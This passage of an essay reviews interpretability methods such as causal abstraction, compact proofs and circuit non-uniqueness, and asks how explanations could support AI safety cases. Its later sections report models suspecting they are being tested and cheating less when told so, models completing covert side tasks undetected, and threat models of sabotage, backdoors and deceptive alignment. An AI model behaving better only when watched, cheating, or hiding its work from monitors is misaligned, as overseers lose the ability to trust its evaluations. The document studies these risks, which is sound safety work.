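Retraining also did not make the list of features dependable. Ladner and Althoff can prove that a feature stays among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could overtake it within the range. They could prove this for only two or three of the 20. The rest may be stable in practice, since failing to prove stability does not prove instability. Ladner and Althoff think the model's fragility is a reasonable explanation for the low number.

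Even a stable and faithful replacement may lack a feature for something that matters, such as an unfamiliar kind of unsafe request, and someone reading the active features would then see no sign of it. Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large despite retraining can indicate that the replacement has too few features.

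## Joining partial explanations, 2023 to 2026

An attribution graph covers one prompt and a circuit usually covers one narrow task, so an account of a whole network would have to join many of them. Each piece can explain a different group of prompts or a different step of the computation, and errors add up differently in the two cases. In either case, a researcher first needs a way to test a single piece.

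### Testing one piece by swapping states

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. In their account, a readable algorithm is faithful to a network's low-level details when it meets a strict test: it must match the network on ordinary inputs and also when someone makes corresponding changes inside both the algorithm and the network.

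For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it starts by adding the first two. Her algorithm computes *P* = *X* + *Y* and then outputs *P* + *Z*. On the input 2, 3, 4, it outputs 9. On the input 5, 1, 9, *P* is 6. If she puts this 6 in place of *P* in the first run, the algorithm outputs 6 + 4 = 10. She then copies the network state that she thinks carries *P* from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 10, the test succeeds. If that state instead carried *Y* + *Z*, which is 10 in the second run, the network would output 2 + 10 = 12. Both algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary input, so she needs the swap to distinguish them.

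This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

A single neuron rarely carries a value like *P*, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. It trains a rotation of a layer's activations so that a chosen number of directions carries *P* as well as possible. The search needs a proposed algorithm, and it assumes that the network stores *P* linearly.

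### Dividing up the inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They compared seven causal models, in which *P* was one of the numbers, the sum of two of them or the sum of all three. For each model, they searched each of the network's 12 layers for 256 directions that carried *P*.

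The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and had added them all by layer 11. In between, every causal model with a partial sum was only partly accurate. *X* + *Y* was the most accurate of the pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to *Z* while it processes *Y*.

If 70 per cent of swaps succeed, the algorithm might describe the network correctly on most inputs and incorrectly on the rest, or it might be misleading on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the network was at different stages of the addition on different inputs, so they assigned each causal model its own share of the inputs. Their program records which pairs of inputs give successful swaps under each causal model. For each model, it collects inputs, starting with those that succeed most often, for as long as the average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.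 It assigns the largest collection to the corresponding model, then repeats the process on the remaining inputs.

Any inputs left over go to the trivial model, in which *P* is the complete sum. This model was perfectly accurate at every layer, because swapping everything that determines the answer makes the network give the other run's answer, wherever it does the adding. The trivial model is perfectly faithful but contains no information about how the network adds. Every network has such a model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a causal model with a single hidden variable can represent any black box.

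Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model the strength of an explanation, which is close to its scope. They measured strength at several levels of faithfulness. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". When they required every swap to succeed, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs, but two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent of swaps to succeed, single causal models covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing. The addition task showed the same pattern.

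Combining models recovered much of the scope that a strict standard of faithfulness had removed. It also made the explanation less simple, though Pîslar and colleagues did not measure by how much. Besides the causal models themselves, a reader has to know which one applies to each input. A rule such as "when *X* is at most 3" would be short, but the program produces a list, and a list that assigns 1,000 inputs to three causal models can take about 1,600 bits. The list also doesn't cover any input outside it. The researchers avoided this problem because they could test every possible input, but nobody can do that for a language model in ordinary use.

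The program also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. It therefore does not test the effect of combining a state from one group with an input from another, which an explanation of the whole network would have to predict.

### What a score can certify

Researchers usually estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample of swaps and report one number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to add a statistical guarantee to that estimate. If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, a standard 95 per cent interval extends √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) either side of the estimate, so a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 tests. This interval is not valid if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, so Asiaee uses a sequence of intervals that hold however often the researcher checks. One version, which narrows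 quickly when the results vary little, needed 64 tests to certify a claim that took 1,141 with a cruder version.

Such a guarantee applies only to the swaps the researcher chose to sample. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and built simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then gave each of these units a fixed probability of being swapped and recorded how often the simplified network agreed with the original.

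| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement, half of units swapped | Agreement, a tenth swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Units whose activity varies most | 69% | 99% |
| Units merged by a fitted formula | 56% | 98% |
| Units picked at random | 52% | 95% |

Even a random half of the units agrees with the original 95 per cent of the time under mild swaps, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that anyone has found the right units. Similarly, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads all recovered 96 or 97 per cent of the behaviour, which gives little reason to prefer one circuit to another. Asiaee accepts that his method solves the problem of estimating a score but does not settle whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

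### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can rule out rare failures that a sample could miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that was smaller by 1, then copied whatever it attended to. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, for instance, it would put about 77 per cent of its attention on 31.

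The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work. They have to assume the worst possible effect from any part of the network that the explanation does not cover. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
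| Check simplified inputs only | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simplified versions of an input, which contain at most three different numbers, then it is right on the input itself. Checking only the simplified versions made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof a further 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

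The last two proofs are equally long, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy as the other. The better proof uses the fact that some quantities in the network vary a lot with one number in the input and hardly at all with another, so it need not assume the worst about both at once. Better understanding of the network improved the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Gross and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared networks. Some proofs treat the head's attention as depending on a single direction, the size of a number. Where that simplification fitted a network better, a proof of the same length gave a tighter guarantee.

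Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, has a related aim. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's attempt to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language.

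Proof length here mostly measures a computer's work. A proof with two million operations is short for a machine, but no one would read it through. A person would read the argument that the calculation gives a valid guarantee, but Gross and colleagues left that argument's length out of their measure because it is so much smaller. They also acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing substantially new about the networks.

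### How small errors compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was that small unexplained errors built up. The head's attention depends on the product of several matrices (tables of weights). The error was small when Gross and colleagues simplified the finished product, but when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

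In practice, errors rarely all have the same sign. If twenty errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 4 or 5 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 20. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't all have the same sign. If so, some explanations could be accurate in practice even though there is no short proof that they are. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case.

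A similar calculation applies to explanations that cover successive steps of a computation. Suppose twenty explanations are each wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. In the worst case, their errors all fall on different inputs, so all twenty are right on only 80 per cent of inputs. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). It is much higher only if the errors tend to fall on the same inputs, and it can't exceed 99 per cent. With 100 explanations, the figure is zero in the worst case and 37 per cent if the errors are independent. To guarantee that all twenty explanations are right on 99 per cent of inputs, each could be wrong on only one input in 2,000, on average.

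These figures describe how often every piece is right at once. The combined explanation may still predict the right output when one piece is wrong, if the later steps don't depend on the mistake. But the guarantee of 80 per cent holds only if someone has measured all twenty error rates on the same set of inputs, so it doesn't apply when researchers each test their own piece on their own prompts.

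When the pieces divide up the inputs, as in the addition experiment, the errors do not accumulate in this way, because each input needs only one piece. Twenty pieces that are each wrong on 1 per cent of their own inputs are together right on 99 per cent of all inputs, as long as every input goes to the correct piece. If 5 per cent of inputs go to the wrong piece and so get a wrong explanation, the figure falls to about 94 per cent.

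### When explanations of parts add up

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions that explanations of a network's parts must meet to explain the whole network. They separate the network's parts and how they connect from what each part computes.

Their first condition is that two ways of reaching an explanation must give the same result. Suppose a researcher divides the adding network in two and labels the first part "adds the first two numbers" because of where it sits in the wiring. She must reach the same label if she ignores the wiring and watches what the part does. Otherwise the label may describe something the part does not do.

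The second condition is that each explanation must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part from it. "Adds the first two numbers" meets this condition. "A mathematical function" is true of every part and fails it, so the condition excludes explanations that are faithful only because they are empty. Gauderis and colleagues allow some error. For every part *f* that the researcher explains, with *f*\* the version rebuilt from her explanation, they require

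distance(*f*, *f*\*) ≤ *ε*,

where she chooses the tolerance *ε* and the inputs on which to measure the distance.

They argue that anyone who can rebuild every part can recover the behaviour of the whole by joining the parts. This is true if the rebuilt parts are exact. If they are only approximate, the argument needs a further premise, because later parts can magnify earlier errors. Suppose three parts in a row each multiply their input by ten, and each rebuilt part may be off by 0.1. The total error can then be 0.1 after the first part, 1.1 after the second and 11.1 after the third. A rebuilt part's outputs also differ slightly from the original's, so they may fall outside the range on which the researcher tested the next part. To join explanations safely, she therefore needs to know how much each part magnifies errors and whether its explanation holds for the inputs it will receive.

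Many explanations can meet both conditions, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest total description. They count the bits needed to describe the wiring, the parts, and the link between the parts and concepts that people understand. In an invented example, a component takes 1,000 bits to describe. A researcher splits it into ten parts of 60 bits each, with 150 bits of wiring, for a total of 750. The split is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 250 bits to the description of the link to human concepts. Splitting further makes each part simpler but adds wiring, and with too much wiring, nobody can follow how the parts interact.

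How hard it is to relate parts to human concepts depends on the reader, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues hope that the regularities a network uses will often be ones that people recognise, so that a shorter description is also easier to understand, but they treat this as a conjecture. They also warn that if someone divides the network in the wrong places, every part can have a correct explanation and the whole will still make no sense.

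### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Two partial explanations may each pass their tests and still conflict. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

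They found 85 circuits in this one network that gave the right answer on their own. Each circuit's activity was consistent with an average of about 536 interpretations as logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two algorithms and looking for each in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 places, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

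Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each task.

Joining partial explanations multiplies the number of possible complete ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could combine with any of these. If the earlier layers had ten valid circuits, there would be more than 32,000 complete explanations.

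Some of these conflicts are less serious than others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two copies of a mechanism, as GPT-2 small does to some extent with its backup heads. Each copy can then be sufficient without being the circuit the network relies on. Partial explanations can therefore be combined if each is presented only as a sufficient circuit, but not if each is presented as the mechanism.

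The same thing happens in ordinary language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer, Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the right one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets could easily have reported it as the mechanism.

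Simplicity is not enough to decide which explanation to keep. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest circuit still left several candidates, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be ruled out for having one extra unit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable for large networks.

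Stronger assumptions can help identify a single explanation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives conditions under which only one set of high-level factors fits a network, ignoring the order of the factors. One condition is, roughly, that some neurons contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to many. Researchers who rely on this result have to show that their network meets the conditions.

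### The cost of a flexible translation

Interchange intervention accuracy also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs if the translation is unrestricted. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states. Each state then contains enough information to identify its input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. The accuracy can therefore be high even when the translation, rather than the network, computes those variables.

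They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task. With a flexible enough translation, the standard explanation of the task reached 100 per cent accuracy on these models. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that the translation's complexity provides some of the information missing from the score.

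Distributed alignment search avoids the problem by allowing only rotations. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and a rotation could miss it. Researchers must therefore balance accuracy against the simplicity of the translation, with no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. An explanation's length should arguably include the length of its translation, because otherwise a short algorithm with a very long translation will look both simple and faithful.

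### Whether agreement among methods is evidence

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of networks have a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

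Correcting for many comparisons removes only the easy cases. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that the tests often don't single out one explanation. It recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations do equally well, it recommends reporting them all. It also recommends running the same analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. The probability of the real network beating all twenty such copies by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

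Such a comparison also helps determine how much evidence the agreement of two methods provides, the question that divided Levins and his critics. Suppose each method reports a mechanism in 90 per cent of networks that have it and in 30 per cent of those that don't. One positive report then triples the odds that the mechanism is present. If the methods make their mistakes independently, two positive reports multiply the odds by nine. If they always make the same mistakes, the second report adds nothing and the odds are still only tripled.

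Methods that share an assumption tend to make the same mistakes. Sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search both look for linear directions, so both may misread information that a network stores in another form. Running both on random networks would show how often they agree when there is nothing to find. This test would miss some shared mistakes, because a trained network can lack the proposed mechanism but still have other structure that misleads both methods.

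Yavuz gives an example of checks that agreed because they shared a flaw. He found 12 neurons that seemed to help a small language model choose the right capital city. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for reworded questions and new countries. But all of these checks set the neurons to zero. When he replaced their activity with values from questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activity on every question. The model depended on that activity, but he found no evidence that it carried information about a particular city.

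## What safety cases ask of explanations, 2024 to 2026

How faithful an explanation in a safety case has to be, and how wide its scope, depends on the claim it supports. A wrong account of how a small model recalls capital cities does little harm, but a similar mistake could do much more if a developer cited the explanation as a reason to release a powerful model.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version for AI, in which a developer argues that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the International AI Safety Report defines safety cases partly by reference to this paper, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI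 models, has published templates for parts of safety cases.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim. An argument breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The case also states the argument's assumptions.

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for programming. It claims that the model is very unlikely to plant a harmful backdoor (a hidden means of access) in the company's code. It argues that the model probably wouldn't try, and that human reviewers would probably catch it if it did. Its evidence is that the model planted no backdoors in 10,000 test tasks, and that reviewers found 95 of 100 backdoors planted by engineers. The developer assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests, and that its backdoors would be no harder to spot than the engineers'.

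A critic could accept both test results and still reject the claim, because either assumption may be false. Evidence about the model's internals could support a smaller claim directly, by showing that the model isn't planning a backdoor when it writes code. It could also support an assumption, by showing that the model doesn't change its behaviour when it suspects a test. To support the assumption, the explanation only has to rule out one influence on the test results, which remain the main evidence.

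Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into four categories. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness). For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisors (deference). Internal evidence bears most directly on trustworthiness, since a well-meaning model and one waiting for a chance to cause harm can produce the same outputs. It could also help with inability, if it exposed a skill that the model was hiding, and with control, if a monitor read the model's activations as it worked. Deference still requires someone to establish that the advisors are trustworthy.

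*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a 2024 post by Roger Grosse on Anthropic's research blog, includes a sketch of a safety case that relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. The sketches are hypothetical examples, not company policy, and Grosse acknowledged that none fully addresses the risk of sabotage. Anthropic had earlier described this kind of demonstration as an unsolved research problem in its scaling policy.

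Any case of this kind depends on inferring a model's behaviour from measurements of its activations. Researchers would have to find the features the model uses when it plans to deceive or sabotage, show by intervention that such plans depend on those features, and then show that the features stay inactive throughout the model's work. Each step can fail in ways that researchers have already seen in smaller networks. Their list of features may be incomplete, the model may be able to produce the same behaviour without those features, and its later work may differ from the work they examined.

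### Three claims an explanation might support

Safety cases could use explanations to support cause claims, absence claims or all-clear claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Example | Faithfulness needed | Scope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: a known behaviour has a given cause | The model deleted the files because it thought the user had allowed it | Mechanistic, along the path from the cause to the behaviour | The inputs on which the behaviour occurred |
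| Absence: a given mechanism is missing | No mechanism makes the model behave better when it suspects a test | Mechanistic, with a known chance of overlooking that mechanism | Every input on which the mechanism might act |
| All-clear: no dangerous mechanism exists | Nothing in the model will lead it to sabotage its users' work | Mechanistic and complete, or with a proven limit on what the unexplained part can do | Every input the model will receive in use |

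Researchers can already support some cause claims. Lindsey and colleagues tested the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku without needing to understand the rest of the network. It is harder to show that a mechanism is the only cause. A developer who removes one cause of a bad behaviour may find that another keeps producing it, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Cause claims are useful after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, lists investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, among the things a safety case should cover.

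The strength of a claim that a model lacks a mechanism depends on how likely the search was to find it if present. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain mechanism, and a search for it finds nothing. If the search detects the mechanism 90 per cent of the time when it is present, and never reports one that isn't there, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If it detects the mechanism only half the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting the mechanism in test models, but a mechanism that arose in ordinary training may be harder to find.

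An overall faithfulness score is a poor substitute for this detection rate. A replacement network that reproduces 80 per cent of a model's activity may still miss the mechanism because it lies in the other 20 per cent, as seems to have happened when Haiku refused the disguised request. An explanation with larger errors could be better evidence that a mechanism is absent, provided the errors were in parts of the computation unrelated to that mechanism.

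An all-clear claim covers dangers nobody has thought of, so no list of successful searches can establish it. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues had the right form, because they allowed for whatever the explanation left out, but they covered only tiny networks. Behavioural tests don't establish an all-clear claim either. If a model does nothing harmful on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Over a billion requests, that would be 300,000 harmful actions. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

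### Why developers want evidence from inside

A developer who calls a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". One threat is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released the month before. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misaligned behaviour. This makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model behaved well only for the test, because it might suspect a test just as often in real use, or behave the same whether or not it suspects one.

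Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by changing what they tell it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial environment. If it holds more widely, a good score from the new model is weaker evidence of good conduct than the same score from the old one.

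Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result with six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what was being tested moved its success rate in opposite directions.

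All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness of testing by lowering every score, since some models may be safer than their scores suggest. The developer needs to know how the model interpreted the test and how that affected its choices.

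A model's written reasoning sometimes contains this information but may not be reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Activations might reveal a suspicion that the model never writes down.

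Barez and colleagues give a more general reason to examine a model's internals. Standard behavioural safety measures, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They add that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures either.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

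A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic calls its studies of activations "white-box analyses", and the card for Mythos 5.2 uses them to measure the model's awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the internal readings contain no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 means the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

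Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Each high score amounts to a causal claim that suspicion of a test influenced something the model chose to do in that transcript. The scope of these claims is the set of audit transcripts. A judge's score is weaker evidence of a cause than a successful intervention would be.

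cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. If a model notices a test and decides to mention it, the result may still be a good guide to what it would do elsewhere. If it notices a test and decides not to sabotage the task, the result is misleading. Researchers could separate these cases by suppressing the internal signal of awareness, running the same scenarios again and comparing the outcomes.

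The three published figures also can't show how fast awareness is growing, because they were measured differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, that model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. That figure counts any such thought, while the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 counts only those that the judge tied to a choice. The 96 per cent comes from a different organisation's tests.

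The tools used on Mythos Preview included a sparse autoencoder. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, it was trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, using one snapshot from the model's later training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter an output, to find the features that mattered most to it. This method can support a claim that a labelled feature contributed to a particular action, but not a claim that the model has no dangerous mechanisms, because such a mechanism might have no labelled feature at that layer. A later card, for Claude Opus 4.7, treated such analyses as routine.

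In the card for Mythos 5.1, white-box analyses take up about four of the nearly fifty pages on alignment, while the behavioural audit takes up about eighteen. Page counts are a crude measure of how much weight the analyses carry, but they also appear under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", so their main role is to check an assumption behind the behavioural tests. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence.

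The rating for Mythos 5.2 stayed at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each risk and then in effect decides by feel. If he is right, it would be hard to tell how much the internal evidence contributed to the rating.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Developers have also begun to publish something closer to a full safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages, covering nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Its argument relies on the assumption that these nine omit no important pathway.

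Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes that assumption one of its eight main claims about misalignment, that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient". Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four narrower claims support this one, about experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Internal evidence fits most naturally into the last. Each of the four concludes at most that such misalignment is "unlikely", so the conclusion that it is "very unlikely" requires them to be at least partly independent.

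The report is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe, so the case doesn't depend on such misalignment being absent. This caution makes sense because a tendency that affects everything a model does should show up in a sample of transcripts, but one that appears only in rare contexts may not. Anthropic lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

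OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and it guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Containment belongs to Clymer and colleagues' control category and requires little explanation of the model, since a secure sandbox works whatever the model's motives are. Alignment tests and monitoring depend more on understanding the model, and could use evidence from its internals.

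In September, OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It also wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. If that documentation relied on evidence about the model's internals, the scope of the explanations would have to include changes to the model over time as well as different inputs. Training changes the weights, so an explanation that was faithful to last week's model may not be faithful to this week's, and researchers would have to test it again.

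## Whether a patchwork can support a safety claim, 2024 to 2026

No published explanation covers everything that a commercial language model does. A developer who wants to use explanations in a safety case therefore has to rely on a patchwork of narrow explanations that each hold for some inputs or some parts of the network. Critics have objected that a patchwork misses how the parts work together and the rare cases where harm is most likely.

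### Separate explanations and the whole system

Kästner and Crook criticise the divide-and-conquer approach, which means choosing a separate explanation method for each situation. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would point to the label, but it wouldn't show why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the apple. Researchers traced the error to units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The same weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

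This is a good argument against collecting unconnected explanations, but not against every patchwork. The discovery that explained CLIP's mistake was about a small part of the network, yet it had wide scope because the same units respond to many different pictures.

Kästner and Crook's main success story also covers only part of a network. Researchers explained how the image classifier InceptionV1 uses about 50,000 parameters in its first five layers to detect curves. Early units detect short pieces of line, later ones join these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a curve detector by hand to follow this description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test of the description, but the description could pass it even if the network confused apples with phones in its later layers.

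Kästner and Crook recommend coordinated research, in which each finding guides the search for the next and researchers work out how the parts interact. They grant that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. Their view that safety requires insight into the whole system seems right for a claim that a system is safe, since a danger could lie in any part that nobody has examined. It is too strong for a claim about what caused one known failure.

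### Whether safety needs a short account of the model

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in a 2025 AI Frontiers article, go further and doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an account that people can read. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. A short account will leave out those cases, which are often the risky ones. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers worked for months to find the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

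But a reviewer may only need to know why the model has one property, and explaining that can take far less space. Suppose a program looks up its replies in a table with a trillion entries, which nobody has read. Its last line replaces any reply that contains a 16-digit number with an apology. No short summary of the table could be accurate, but the last line is enough to show that the program will never reveal a 16-digit card number. This explanation is short, exact and valid for every edge case. Rao's theorem about shortest programs doesn't rule it out, because the explanation doesn't have to reproduce the program's replies.

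However, a property that is easy to state can still be hard to explain. Without the last line, the claim "never reveals a 16-digit number" would be just as short, but someone might have to check a trillion entries to establish it. A safety property can therefore have a short explanation only if the network has something like that last line, a narrow point through which every relevant output must pass.

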